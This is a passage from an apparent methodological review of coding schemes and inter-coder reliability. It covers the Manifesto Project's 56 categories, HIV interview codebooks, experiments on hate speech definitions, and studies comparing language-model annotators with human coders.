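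The experiments suggest that codebook writers should check the boundaries between categories before worrying about how many there are. If a codebook splits persuasion into commercial and political, an oil company's poster on the carbon tax could fit either category, which is a bigger concern than having four categories.

### Ninety-six annotation studies

Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations*, examined whether the number of categories affects agreement. They pooled 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of word senses, the transcription of intonation, and phonetic transcription. Agreement averaged 81 per cent and ranged from 13 to 100 per cent. For word senses, they cite a 2009 survey by Roberto Navigli, who put the upper limit of agreement at 90 per cent for coarse or two-way distinctions and at 67 to 80 per cent for fine ones.

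Agreement fell as the number of categories rose, but the paper is inconsistent about how steeply. Its table of results gives a standardised regression weight of −0.09 (p = 0.026) for the number of categories and −0.28 for the number of coders, while the running text swaps the two figures. The table is probably wrong. Its −0.09 is based on 334 agreement figures, the same total that Bayerl and Paul used when they examined the number of coders field by field. Their weights for categories within each field are also closer to −0.28, at −0.29 for word senses (after they dropped one outlying study), −0.21 for intonation and −0.22 for phonetics.

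The effect is modest even at the larger figure. With a weight of −0.28, the number of categories accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in agreement, and with −0.09 it would account for less than 1 per cent.

Training was associated with bigger differences in agreement. Coders with intensive training, which lasted from two days to several months, agreed on 86 per cent of items on average, compared with 75 per cent for lightly trained coders and 70 per cent for untrained ones. The figure for intensive training comes from only five studies, which may have differed from the others in many ways.

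Training is also the closest thing in the analysis to a more detailed definition, since trainers explain categories and settle doubtful cases. But trainers also pass on habits that are not written in the codebook. Bayerl and Paul could not test the wording of definitions, because they analysed the eight features that enough studies reported, and definition length was not one of them.

They also had to use raw percentages because too few studies reported kappa, and they accept that a chance-corrected analysis might find a smaller effect or none. They could not separate the effect of having many categories from the effect of having similar ones. The experiments with the 40 verbs suggest that similarity between categories causes most of the loss in agreement.

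### Fifty-six categories for party manifestos

The best-known coding scheme in political science belongs to the Manifesto Project, also called the Comparative Manifesto Project. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) describes the project as covering nearly 4,000 manifestos from more than 50 countries. A country specialist divides each manifesto into statements that each express one political idea, then assigns every statement to one of 56 categories in seven domains, such as the economy or external relations.

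A passage from a New Zealand manifesto, which Benoit (2011) reproduces in the lecture slides *Day 3*, shows how fine the distinctions are. Two consecutive sentences about unemployment yield four statements, paraphrased here with the project's official answers:

| Statement | Official category |
|---|---|
| Joblessness wastes productive effort. | Productivity: positive |
| The party supports full employment. | Economic goals |
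| It supports the dignity of labour. | Labour groups: positive |
| It will not use unemployment to balance the economy. | Labour groups: positive |

A coder could reasonably put the last statement under economic goals, next to full employment, but the official answer is in a different domain.

*Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2012) tested how well trained coders could apply the scheme. The coders worked online on a British and a New Zealand text from the project's materials, with 17 coders taking one test and 12 the other. The texts were already divided into statements, so the coders only had to choose categories. The researchers compared the coders with each other and with the project's master coding. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should simplify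 the scheme significantly. Benoit and colleagues later described the coders' reliability as low, and blamed the scheme's complexity and the uncertain boundaries between many of its categories.

These errors affect the project's most widely used product, a left-right score equal to the percentage of statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. In one set of tests Benoit presents, a text scored 25.2 under the master coding, while the median coder's result was 5.96.

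Random mistakes pull such a score towards zero. Suppose that 40 of a manifesto's 100 statements are right-wing, 15 are left-wing and 45 are neither, which gives a score of 25. If a coder misplaces 40 per cent of the statements, and the misplaced ones land on the left and the right equally often, the mistakes cancel out and the score shrinks by 40 per cent, to 15. Averaging the scores of more coders would not correct this, because each coder's score would shrink in the same way.

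On this simple model, coders would have to misplace about three-quarters of the statements to turn 25.2 into 5.96. More likely, the coders also differed from the master coding in a consistent direction. Andrea Volkens produced the master coding alone, so the gap does not show who was right. Nearly every manifesto in the data set has had only one coder, so users of the published scores have no disagreements between coders to examine.

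### Economic, social or neither

Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit all worked on the 2016 study, which used a far simpler scheme. Readers first decide whether a sentence concerns economic policy, social policy or neither. They then place economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social ones on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. This leaves 11 possible codes instead of 56, and a reader who is one step out on a scale makes only a small error. All four statements about unemployment would presumably count as economic.

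Besides the unclear boundaries, Benoit and colleagues had a practical reason for rejecting the 56 categories. They wanted to use paid online workers from around the world, and they thought it impossible to explain such a complex scheme in clear, precise instructions that these workers could follow. If they were right, a longer codebook would not have made the scheme usable for these workers.

Benoit and colleagues gave the same short instructions to the crowd and to a small group of political scientists, who coded 18,263 sentences from British manifestos of 1987 to 2010. They report that the crowd's results were indistinguishable from those of expert approaches. The detailed estimates in their supplement, *Crowd-sourced coding of political texts*, show less uniform agreement. For the Conservative manifesto of 1987, experts and crowd nearly agreed on economic policy, at 1.21 and 1.07. On social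 policy, the experts' estimate was 0.78 and the crowd's was −0.05, with uncertainty intervals that do not overlap. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has since given language models a closely similar task.

These numbers describe whole manifestos. A crowd's average can be sensible even if its members often disagree about single sentences, so the estimates do not measure how much the simpler scheme improved the reproducibility of sentence-level coding.

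### What broad categories lose

The obvious reply to all this is that coarse categories buy agreement by throwing information away. Benoit's slides take the idea to its limit with a procedure that is perfectly reliable, which is to code every statement in every manifesto as "Economic growth: positive". (Alpha would give no credit for this. With only one category in use, expected disagreement is zero and the coefficient is undefined.)

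Less extreme mergers also lose useful distinctions. *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025) gives the example of skiing and snowboarding, which share one category for self-propelled motion in a widely used database of meanings. A program that must reason about equipment or skills needs to tell them apart. Similarly, the Manifesto Project has separate categories for favourable and unfavourable mentions of the European Union, and a researcher who studies attitudes to Europe cannot recover them from text coded only as "economic, social or neither".

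Palmer and colleagues distinguish the senses that people can tell apart from the senses that an application needs, and they concede that grouping senses is of little use if it loses too much information. The OntoNotes rule tests only whether people can tell the groups apart. For manifestos, Benoit and colleagues argue that most users want party positions on a few general dimensions, but they wrote a separate task when they wanted something more specific, on immigration.

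The reply is therefore persuasive when coders can apply the distinction consistently and someone needs it, but much less so when they cannot. If two trained people regularly disagree about whether a statement expresses an economic goal or support for labour groups, the data contain both categories but do not reliably distinguish them. A researcher who needs that distinction has to find a better boundary, because keeping the old one does not preserve the information.

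### Language models on the same schemes

Experts and language models both disagree over fine distinctions between word senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, asked three professional lexicographers to choose WordNet senses for 363 words in context, selected because model outputs conflicted with the existing labels. The lexicographers' kappa, in a version for three or more coders, was 0.537, and all three disagreed with one another on 29 items. The available senses included separate ones for "however" as concession and "however" as contrast.

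Each of four ways of merging senses raised both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy. On these items, a leading model scored significantly below the experts with fine senses but within their range with coarse ones. As in the first study of the 29 verbs, the researchers regraded choices made among fine senses, and nobody chose among the coarse senses directly. The items were also unusually hard. On the full benchmark of 4,861 items, the best model picked the accepted fine sense 95.6 per cent of the time, so most uses of a word are easy to classify even with WordNet's fine senses.

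Manifestos are harder for models. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, gave eight models the titles of the 56 categories, some decision rules and eight examples. The rules covered pairs of categories that coders often confuse, such as general statements about equality and concrete plans to expand welfare. They drew the statements to be coded from 513 manifestos in 32 languages and oversampled rare categories.

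| Models | Same category as the human coder | Same domain as the human coder |
|---|---|---|
| Four cheaper models, 150,000 statements | 21–34% | 38–57% |
| Four stronger models, 30,000 statements | 31–48% | 53–65% |

These figures, which Li and Fang call accuracy, measure the models' agreement with a single human coder. That coder was not always consistent. The human codes differed in 161 of the 590 sets of identical statements that Li and Fang found within the same manifesto, although the context may justify some of the differences. Li and Fang also ran the models with little or no reasoning, so the models may be able to score higher.

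The domain column shows the same answers graded only by the first digit of the code, and its figures are higher for the same reason that grouped senses scored higher. But using broad categories would remove less than half of the disagreement here. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the cheaper models, matched the human category for 32 per cent of statements. It chose another category in the right domain for 25 per cent, and missed the domain or gave no valid answer for the remaining 43 per cent. Even when Li and Fang told the cheaper models the correct domain and listed only its categories, the models matched the human code only 50 to 55 per cent of the time.

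In pilot runs, Li and Fang also attached the project's complete coding handbook to the prompt, saw no improvement, and went back to the short version. They did not publish scores for those runs, so this is weak evidence that a fuller codebook would not have helped.

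## Interview codebooks and hate speech definitions, where wording was added

Many researchers want to keep a category, such as "hate speech", without splitting or merging it. When coders disagree about what belongs in it, the researchers write more instructions. Teams that code interviews have done this over many rounds, usually while changing other things. Two groups studying hate speech ran randomised experiments, which give much clearer evidence about the effect of the wording.

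### Eight rounds on HIV interviews

In 1998, Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a standard format for codebook entries, for teams who code the same interviews. Each entry has six parts: the name of the code, a brief definition, a full definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule and examples.

Daniel Hruschka and colleagues built on this format in *Reliability in Coding Open-ended Data* (2004), which covers three HIV-related studies in the United States and Zimbabwe. Their coders agreed little at first, but after repeated rounds of revising the codebook and recoding, most codes reached a kappa of 0.8 or more. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) note in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* that one study of 24 interviews took eight rounds.

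It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better wording. Campbell and colleagues, citing Hruschka's team among others, summarise the usual advice, which is to drop or merge unreliable codes between tests as well as clarify the definitions. Dropping codes can raise the average even if agreement on the remaining codes doesn't change. If eight codes have a kappa of 0.8 and two have a kappa of 0.3, the average is 0.70, and deleting the two weak codes raises it to 0.80. Agreement could also rise because coders talk between rounds, and a codebook tested in eight rounds has eight chances to pass by luck. The HIV studies are good evidence that a team can reach high agreement on open-ended interviews if it works at it, but they don't isolate the effect of the definitions.

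### Deciding which passage to code

Campbell and colleagues used a similar approach on 101 interviews with people at think tanks and government research units. The interviews averaged 90 minutes, and most transcripts were 20 to 30 pages long. The project's leader and an undergraduate assistant developed the codebook together, testing each version on a new transcript, for a total of 11 transcripts.

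They soon ran into a problem that no definition could fix. One coder would mark a single paragraph as being about, say, organisational change. The other would mark the same paragraph plus the two or three before it, to include the background. Both had chosen the same code, but they had not coded the same item, and the usual agreement measures assume that they had. (Krippendorff proposed a version of alpha in 1995 for coders who mark off passages differently.)

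Their solution was for the leader to code a transcript, then delete the codes but leave brackets around the passages for the assistant to code. Agreement improved, though some of the gain may be artificial, because the assistant knew from the brackets where there was something to code and had no chance to disagree about passages the leader had overlooked. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that brackets could inflate agreement but doubt that this mattered much here, since most of the disputes had been about how much text to include. They suggest dividing photographs and video in the same way.

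The final codebook had 60 codes, nine broad and 51 detailed. The article reports these results along the way:

| Step | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| First codebook, with several dozen codes | Low |
| Shared brackets around passages | Better, but unsatisfactory |
| Further rounds of discussion and more precise definitions | 54% for all codes, 65% for the broad codes |
| Negotiation of the remaining differences | 96% for all codes, 97% for the broad codes |

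These percentages are stricter than raw agreement, because they leave out passages where neither coder used the code. If a transcript has 100 bracketed passages, and at least one coder applies "change" to 20 of them and both apply it to 15, Campbell and colleagues count 75 per cent agreement, while raw agreement would be 95 per cent. So 54 per cent is not as bad as it looks, although the team had hoped for 80 to 90.

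They decided against Krippendorff's alpha partly because they mistakenly believed that it assumes all codes are equally likely. Alpha takes the frequency of each code from the data. Their better reason was that alpha treats coders as interchangeable, while the leader knew far more about economic policy research than the assistant did.

Splitting the codebook in half also helped, without changing its wording or categories. Sixty codes were too many to keep in mind, so the coders went through each transcript twice, using half of the codes each time. The length of the list made little difference in the dictionary experiments, but there a coder picks only one sense. Several codes can apply to one interview passage, so the coder has to consider all 60 every time.

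### Agreement reached in meetings

Agreement rose from 54 to 96 per cent without any new definitions. The two coders compared their codes, argued over the differences, and settled 91 per cent of them. The assistant gave way in 69 per cent of the settled cases and the leader in 31 per cent. Campbell and colleagues cite another team that went from 43 to 80 per cent the same way.

Such figures do not measure reproducibility, because the coders had seen each other's answers. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, reviews further objections to negotiation, including that a junior coder may defer to a senior one and that coders may trade concessions to finish the work. Campbell and colleagues discussed this with the assistant and concluded that it was not a serious problem. They may be right, but the assistant was an undergraduate answering a professor's question and may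 not have spoken freely.

Even coders who agree independently can be relying on something outside the codebook. Halpin distinguishes internal reliability, which is agreement among the people who developed the codebook, from external reliability, which is agreement among coders who had no part in developing it. Halpin thinks agreement coefficients are appropriate only when researchers want external reliability, and that using them for internal reliability risks an "illusion of rigor".

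Experienced coders can agree much more with each other than with a newcomer. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced coders reached an AC1 of 0.62 in one round on whether items contained stigma. A new coder who joined later had an AC1 of only 0.08 and 0.11 with the two returning coders. The newcomer may have been a poor coder, or the experienced coders may have come to share an understanding that the guidelines did not spell out. Halpin reports Krippendorff's remedy for the second problem, which is to have someone who has not yet worked with the data apply the revised codebook.

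A model is in much the same position as that newcomer. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that language models, unlike human coders, cannot ask about an unclear case while they code. If people agree in a meeting that "change" includes a change of director, and nobody writes it down, the model codes without that rule. High agreement between human coders therefore doesn't guarantee that a codebook is detailed enough for a model.

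Halpin recommends a log that records the date, content and reason for every change to a codebook. A sample entry adds "using a calendar" as an example under a code for adapting to cognitive impairment. If researchers also tested each change separately, on new material with new coders, readers could see what effect the added wording had. Interview studies seldom do this, though the hate speech experiments come closer.

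### Twitter's definition of hateful conduct

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about refugees posted in early 2016, using hashtags that often accompanied insults. Six of the researchers, working in pairs, coded 541 tweets as hate speech or not. They knew the existing definitions, but their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38).

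They then ran an online survey with 20 tweets and 56 participants, randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 participants saw no definition. Everyone rated whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | With definition | Without definition |
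|---|---|---|
| Coded as hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across both groups and all three questions, and was not consistently higher in the group with the definition. For the hate speech question, these values imply that two people who had read the same definition disagreed about roughly a third of the tweets. With 20 tweets, the survey could have missed a small benefit, but not a rise to anywhere near 0.80, the level a content analyst would want.

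People who saw the definition were, however, almost twice as likely to say that Twitter should ban a tweet, and their answers about hate speech and banning differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. The wording may have encouraged this, since the definition was a platform rule that began "You may not", and someone who decides that a tweet breaks a rule will probably want the rule enforced. Participants took the definition seriously but still disagreed about which tweets it covered.

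### Personal judgement, a short definition and full rules

Ross and colleagues concluded that coders needed more detailed instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested roughly that claim in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions are for recording what different people believe, so coders give their own judgement. Under prescriptive instructions, coders are meant to set aside their own views and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines.

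The researchers recruited 60 crowdworkers in Britain and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every worker coded the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 42 words, asking whether the coder personally feels that the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 48 words, of which 29 define hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
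| Prescriptive | 42 words, plus a link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two coders. The article does not give the length of the detailed guidelines.)

Under the short definition, hate speech was abuse that targeted a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Coders given this definition agreed no more than coders asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Coders with the short definition apparently relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines removed more than three-quarters of the disagreement seen under the short definition.

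Kappa rose because coders disagreed less often, not because prevalence shifted. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the published figures, was between 0.67 and 0.72 in all three groups. Discussion and merged categories cannot explain the gain either, because the coders were crowdworkers who answered the same yes-or-no question in every group.

The researchers chose only posts that had divided three earlier coders two to one, because they wanted to provoke disagreement. On ordinary posts, many of which are obviously harmless or obviously hateful, agreement would start higher and have less room to rise. The prescriptive group's prompt also included a sentence asking coders to judge objectively and disregard their feelings, which the short-definition group's prompt did not. The comparison is therefore not purely between a short text and a long one, although one sentence is unlikely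 to account for a gain of 21 percentage points.

### What each text settled

Twitter's definition was longer than the short definition in the second experiment, at 52 words against 29, and neither improved agreement. To see why, it helps to check which decisions they left to the coder. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), by Khurana and colleagues, identifies five aspects that definitions of hate speech often leave open, given here as questions:

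| Open question | Twitter's definition | Short definition |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups count as targets? | Lists ten characteristics, such as race and religion | "Protected group", with women as the example |
| Must the group be a disadvantaged one? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does it matter who is speaking? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What kind of negative statement is enough? | Promoting violence, attacking or threatening | "Abusive" |
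| Must the statement be likely to cause harm? | Not stated for single tweets | Not stated |

Ross and colleagues give "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of a doubtful statement. Twitter's ten characteristics include national origin and religion but not refugee status, so coders could disagree about whether refugees are covered. They must also decide whether an unfair generalisation is an attack. A further 20 of the 52 words concern accounts whose main purpose is to incite harm, which nobody can judge from one tweet. The definition gives the general meaning of hateful conduct, which the coders probably knew already, but doesn't cover the most common kind of doubtful case in a collection of tweets about refugees.

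Two invented rules would settle this example: refugees count as a protected group, and a negative generalisation about a protected group counts as an attack. Together they are shorter than Twitter's definition. If most of the disputed tweets were like this one, such rules should raise agreement much more than another paragraph on the general meaning of hate would.

Nobody has run an experiment that fully separates the effect of a guideline's length from the effect of its content. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the guidelines that worked were both longer and more specific. A cleaner design would give one group a long text on what hate speech is and another group an equally long list of rulings on common cases.

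*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) gives coders rules that do settle cases. A tweet is toxic only if it explicitly targets other people and contains aggression. Coders give one point for each openly aggressive expression and half a point for anything that intensifies it, such as a rhetorical question. A tweet that swears at the writer's own mistake scores a point for aggression but is not toxic, because it doesn't target anyone else.

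Two coders without these criteria agreed on 76.5 per cent of 400 tweets (kappa 0.52), and two different coders with the criteria agreed on 92.5 per cent (kappa 0.75). The first pair were a marketing student and a linguistics student, and the second pair were linguistics graduate students whom Hou had trained, so the gain reflects training and background as well as wording. Agreement was highest for the level of aggression (kappa 0.84), even though this question had three possible answers and the others had two. Coders judged the level by counting words, which is close to coding manifest content.

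The criteria also changed the coders' answers. When Hou compared coders who had the criteria with coders who did not, kappa was only between 0.29 and 0.40, lower than within either pair. This illustrates the validity problem, because the second pair agreed well with each other but used a slightly different meaning of "toxic or offensive" from the first pair.

### When disagreement is the finding

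People differ about what is hateful for reasons other than careless reading. Röttger and colleagues, who defend both kinds of instruction, cite studies in which non-Black coders were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Critics of detailed rules would say that a rule that makes all of these coders give the same answer removes their differences from the data and lets whoever writes the rule decide whose view is recorded.

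*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) makes a related argument that clearer guidelines cannot remove all disagreement. The researchers used about 50 pilot items to find and fix gaps in their guidelines, then had five people code each item independently. All five gave different labels on only about 1 per cent of items. The researchers take this as evidence that the guidelines were clear and that the remaining disagreements reflect real differences over borderline cases. But the low figure is not strong evidence of clarity, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ on only about 4 per cent of items. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from gaps in the guidelines that the pilot missed.

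The reply to the critics is that some uses need one rule that everybody applies. A social media company cannot remove a post because one moderator dislikes it and keep an identical post because another does not, so companies write long moderation policies, and researchers now give such policies to models. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let people see and challenge the chosen belief. Vague instructions produce data that neither represent a range of opinions nor reflect any one of them consistently.

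Recording a range of opinions properly is also expensive. Three coders per post cannot represent a population, and Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which 641 people rated just 15 examples. Prescriptive rules also have limits, because no guidelines cover every case and coders' biases persist even where the guidance is explicit. In another study Röttger and colleagues cite, prompts designed to reduce racial bias in coding reduced it but did not eliminate it.

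The reply holds when the purpose is to apply a policy, but not when it is to learn how people react. A researcher who wants to know how many images a platform's rules would classify as persuasive needs detailed rules and high agreement. If the question is how many images viewers find persuasive, low agreement is a finding about the viewers, and the researcher should report how their answers were distributed instead of rewriting the codebook until the answers match.

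## Fourteen political science studies recoded by 13 language models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean gave people and language models identical codebooks. They kept the instructions fixed for most of their comparisons, but for one task they also rewrote the codebook in more detail and had the coders classify the same texts again. The hate speech experiments tested new wording only on people.

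### One template for 14 tasks

Nakamura and colleagues used 14 peer-reviewed studies whose conclusions depend on classifying texts. The texts include UN speeches on climate change, medieval advice to rulers, newspaper paragraphs about smoking bans and transcripts of village assemblies in India. From each study they chose one concept, turned it into a yes-or-no question and drew 100 texts at random. Every task has two categories, so the number of categories cannot explain differences between tasks.

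The three researchers, all PhD students, coded the 1,400 texts themselves. They had no training for the task, did not discuss difficult cases and looked nothing up. Thirteen models coded the same texts. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024. In the United States, 165 crowd workers also coded 20 texts each.

Most of the original studies had not published a codebook, so the researchers built new ones from a seven-part template. The template consists of a role for the coder to adopt, the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition, classification rules, alternative names for the category, and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5.5 drafted each codebook from the published article, and the researchers checked the draft against the article. They therefore knew more about each concept than the codebook contained, so this was not a strict test of reproducibility.

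The template limited the definition to ten words and each of three rules, covering yes, no and borderline cases, to ten more. For the climate task, which asks whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat, the borderline rule reads "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction". A coder reading a speech about a sinking island can tell from this rule that the case is difficult, but not whether to answer yes or no. The codebook for survey answers about climate taxes does settle its borderline case, because it counts a general complaint about costs only if the cost is monetary or resembles a tax.

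### How often people agreed

| Concept | Texts that divided the three people, out of 100 | Raw agreement | Highest possible alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Climate taxes | 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Commercial diplomacy | 15 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Western dysfunction | 17 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Fiscal policy | 18 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Climate security | 19 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
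| Village funds | 22 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Moral rhetoric | 23 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Art of rulership | 37 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Gun control | 42 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 45 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 54 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 70 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The first and last columns of figures can be calculated from the published raw agreement. When three coders split over a yes-or-no question, the split is always two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree. The highest possible alpha is what the coders would get if exactly half of all their codes were yes.

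The actual alphas ran from 0.87 down to −0.02, and seven of the 14 were below 0.4. Only the last two tasks had raw agreement low enough to force alpha below 0.4. In most of the other five, alpha must have been low partly because one answer was much more common than the other.

The coders disagreed about emotive rhetoric in 70 of 100 texts. In one ambiguous example that Nakamura and colleagues print, a British minister praises a colleague's long campaign for a local hospital. Under the codebook, coders look for emotionally charged words. The minister's praise is warm, but it is also standard courtesy in Parliament. The borderline rule mentions strong language without a clear emotional appeal, but again doesn't specify how to code it.

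### How models compared with people

On the seven more reliable tasks, alpha between human coders averaged 0.61, and recent models' average alpha with the human coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven less reliable tasks, the human average was 0.28 and the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which the paper calls observational equivalence. Mistral 7B was the main exception. On the nine tasks with the highest raw agreement, it matched people on 78 per cent of texts, while the other first-round models matched them on 89 to 91 per cent.

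A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another if it is more consistent than they are. Suppose two people sort texts into two categories, and each independently gives the usual answer 80 per cent of the time. They agree with each other on 68 per cent of texts, but a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them on 80 per cent. The usual answer may still be wrong. Something like this may have happened in the study, because taking a majority vote among the models raised their alpha with individual people by 0.07 on average, and a majority vote among the people raised their alpha with individual models by 0.08.

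The models also match human coders only at a low level of agreement. Even in the better half of the tasks, average alpha between human coders was below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. When a model matches human coders at an alpha of 0.28, most content analysts would discard the human coders' data as too unreliable.

Crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. On the 20 texts per task that the crowd coded, average alpha with the researchers was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for models, and the models were closer to the researchers in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both figures are low partly because half of these texts were the ones on which the models had disagreed most.

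### Models divide over the same texts as people

People and models could have equal averages but disagree about different texts. To check, Nakamura and colleagues scored each text from 0 (all 13 models chose the same answer) to 1 (the models were evenly divided). In the more reliable tasks, the average score was 0.18 for texts on which the three people agreed and 0.55 for texts on which they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.20 and 0.53. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models.

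In a small check, outside experts also agreed with the three researchers less often on texts that divided the models more. They agreed on 90 per cent of codes for the ten texts with the least disagreement among models, and 56 per cent for the ten with the most.

When the three human coders split two to one on a text, the models tended to give the majority answer. An analysis of the first ten models compared their answers with each person's in turn, using only texts on which the other two people disagreed. Because there were only two possible answers, the third person's answer was always the majority one. The models matched it 67 per cent of the time in the easier tasks and 62 per cent in the harder ones, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

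Disagreement between models is therefore a usable sign of ambiguity, and a researcher can compute it for a whole collection without any human codes. But it can miss some ambiguous texts, because models trained on similar text may share an interpretation that people do not. A text that the models all code the same way for that reason will look clear.

Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to find the texts that people disagree on. Seven models coded each text ten times with randomness in their output. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 per cent of the texts that people disagreed on and on 11 per cent of the others. Gemma 3-27B changed its answer on only 2 per cent of the texts that people disagreed on, so repeating it revealed almost none of the human disagreement. For four of the seven models, the difference between the two kinds of text was too small to distinguish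 from chance.

After finding the disputed texts, a researcher still has to work out why the coders disagreed. *How we do things with words* (2019) notes that disagreement between human coders can reveal a weak coding scheme or real ambiguity in the thing measured. A coder may also have misread a clear codebook, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) allows for this in its method for revising codebooks. A model reads the codebook entry for a category of tutoring behaviour, together with utterances that other models coded differently and their stated reasons, and lists the recurring ambiguities. Its instructions are to mark separately any dispute that the entry already settles, and not to put such questions to the human experts. This saves the experts' time and avoids adding a rule to the codebook whenever a model overlooks an existing one.

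### More detail for one task

Nakamura and colleagues tested a more detailed codebook on a task based on Robert Schub's 2022 study of what advisers told American leaders during Cold War crises. Coders decide whether a memo or meeting remark is mainly about the adversary's politics (yes) or military matters (no).

Some texts fit neither description, but the coder still has to choose one. One printed example discusses how to stop France, Belgium and Morocco from sending arms through Zaire to a rebel movement in Angola. It concerns the diplomacy of friendly states, so it is not clearly about an adversary's domestic politics or about the strength and movement of forces.

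One of the three researchers wrote a more detailed codebook, and then all three people and the models recoded the same 100 texts.

| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human raw agreement | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Texts that divided the three people | 54 | about 27 |
| Human-human alpha | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Both alphas are close to the maximum possible for their raw agreement, so the codes must have stayed fairly evenly split between yes and no. The gain therefore came from fewer disagreements, not from a change in prevalence. The two categories also stayed the same, so only the operationalisation depth changed.

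Under the revised codebook, agreement between several recent models and the human coders reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, agreed with the human coders less than before the revision. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not apply longer and more complex instructions consistently.

It is hard to say which words made the difference, because the old and new codebooks in the appendix are nearly identical. The only substantial addition is four example texts, although the article describes the revision as adding clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Both versions define the category as "Discussion of adversary domestic politics and political resolve", and in both the rule for yes begins "Focuses mainly on opponent's political situations". The old version already has an exclusion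 rule for military content and guidance on texts that mix politics with military operations, although this guidance ends with the unhelpful remark that "it may be hard to code".

One explanation is that the appendix prints the wrong version as the original. The template limited each rule to ten words, but the rules presented as original for this task are several times longer, which suggests that someone had already expanded them. If the appendix is right, adding four examples halved the number of disputed texts, which would be a remarkably large effect for a small edit. Either way, the result supports adding some kind of detail but cannot show whether rules or examples reduced the disputes.

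### Coders who wrote the codebook

The bigger problem is that one of the three coders wrote the revision, and all three had already coded the same texts and knew the hoped-for result. A writer who has struggled with a particular memo may unknowingly draft a rule that settles it. The other two coders had worked with the writer for months and could have guessed what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean. Halpin would call agreement among such coders internal reliability. Schub's collection contains more than 5,400 texts, so a fresh sample was available, and having new people code it would have made a much stronger test.

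The task also had more room to improve than most, since it had the second-lowest human agreement. By contrast, a similar revision of the climate taxes codebook could have settled at most ten disputed texts.

Using models answers part of the objection, since they take no part in conversations between researchers and have no memory of the earlier round. But a model's agreement with people could rise after a revision partly because the people recoded too, which changed the standard of comparison. In the earlier arithmetic, a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each person 80 per cent of the time. If a new codebook makes people give the usual answer 90 per cent of the time, the model's agreement with them rises to 90 per cent even if its own answers stay the same. Some of the models' improvement could have come about in this way. The two small models got worse while the human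 codes became more consistent, so their answers, at least, probably changed in response to the wording.

The crowd workers provide better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned 10 of them to the original codebook and 12 to the revised one, and both groups coded the same 20 texts. The workers had no other part in the study, had not seen the texts before, and did not know that a second codebook existed.

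| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement between two workers | 54% | 69% |
| Alpha among workers | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Workers' agreement with the researchers | 60% | 66% |

(The first row follows from the study's published measure of disagreement within each group.)

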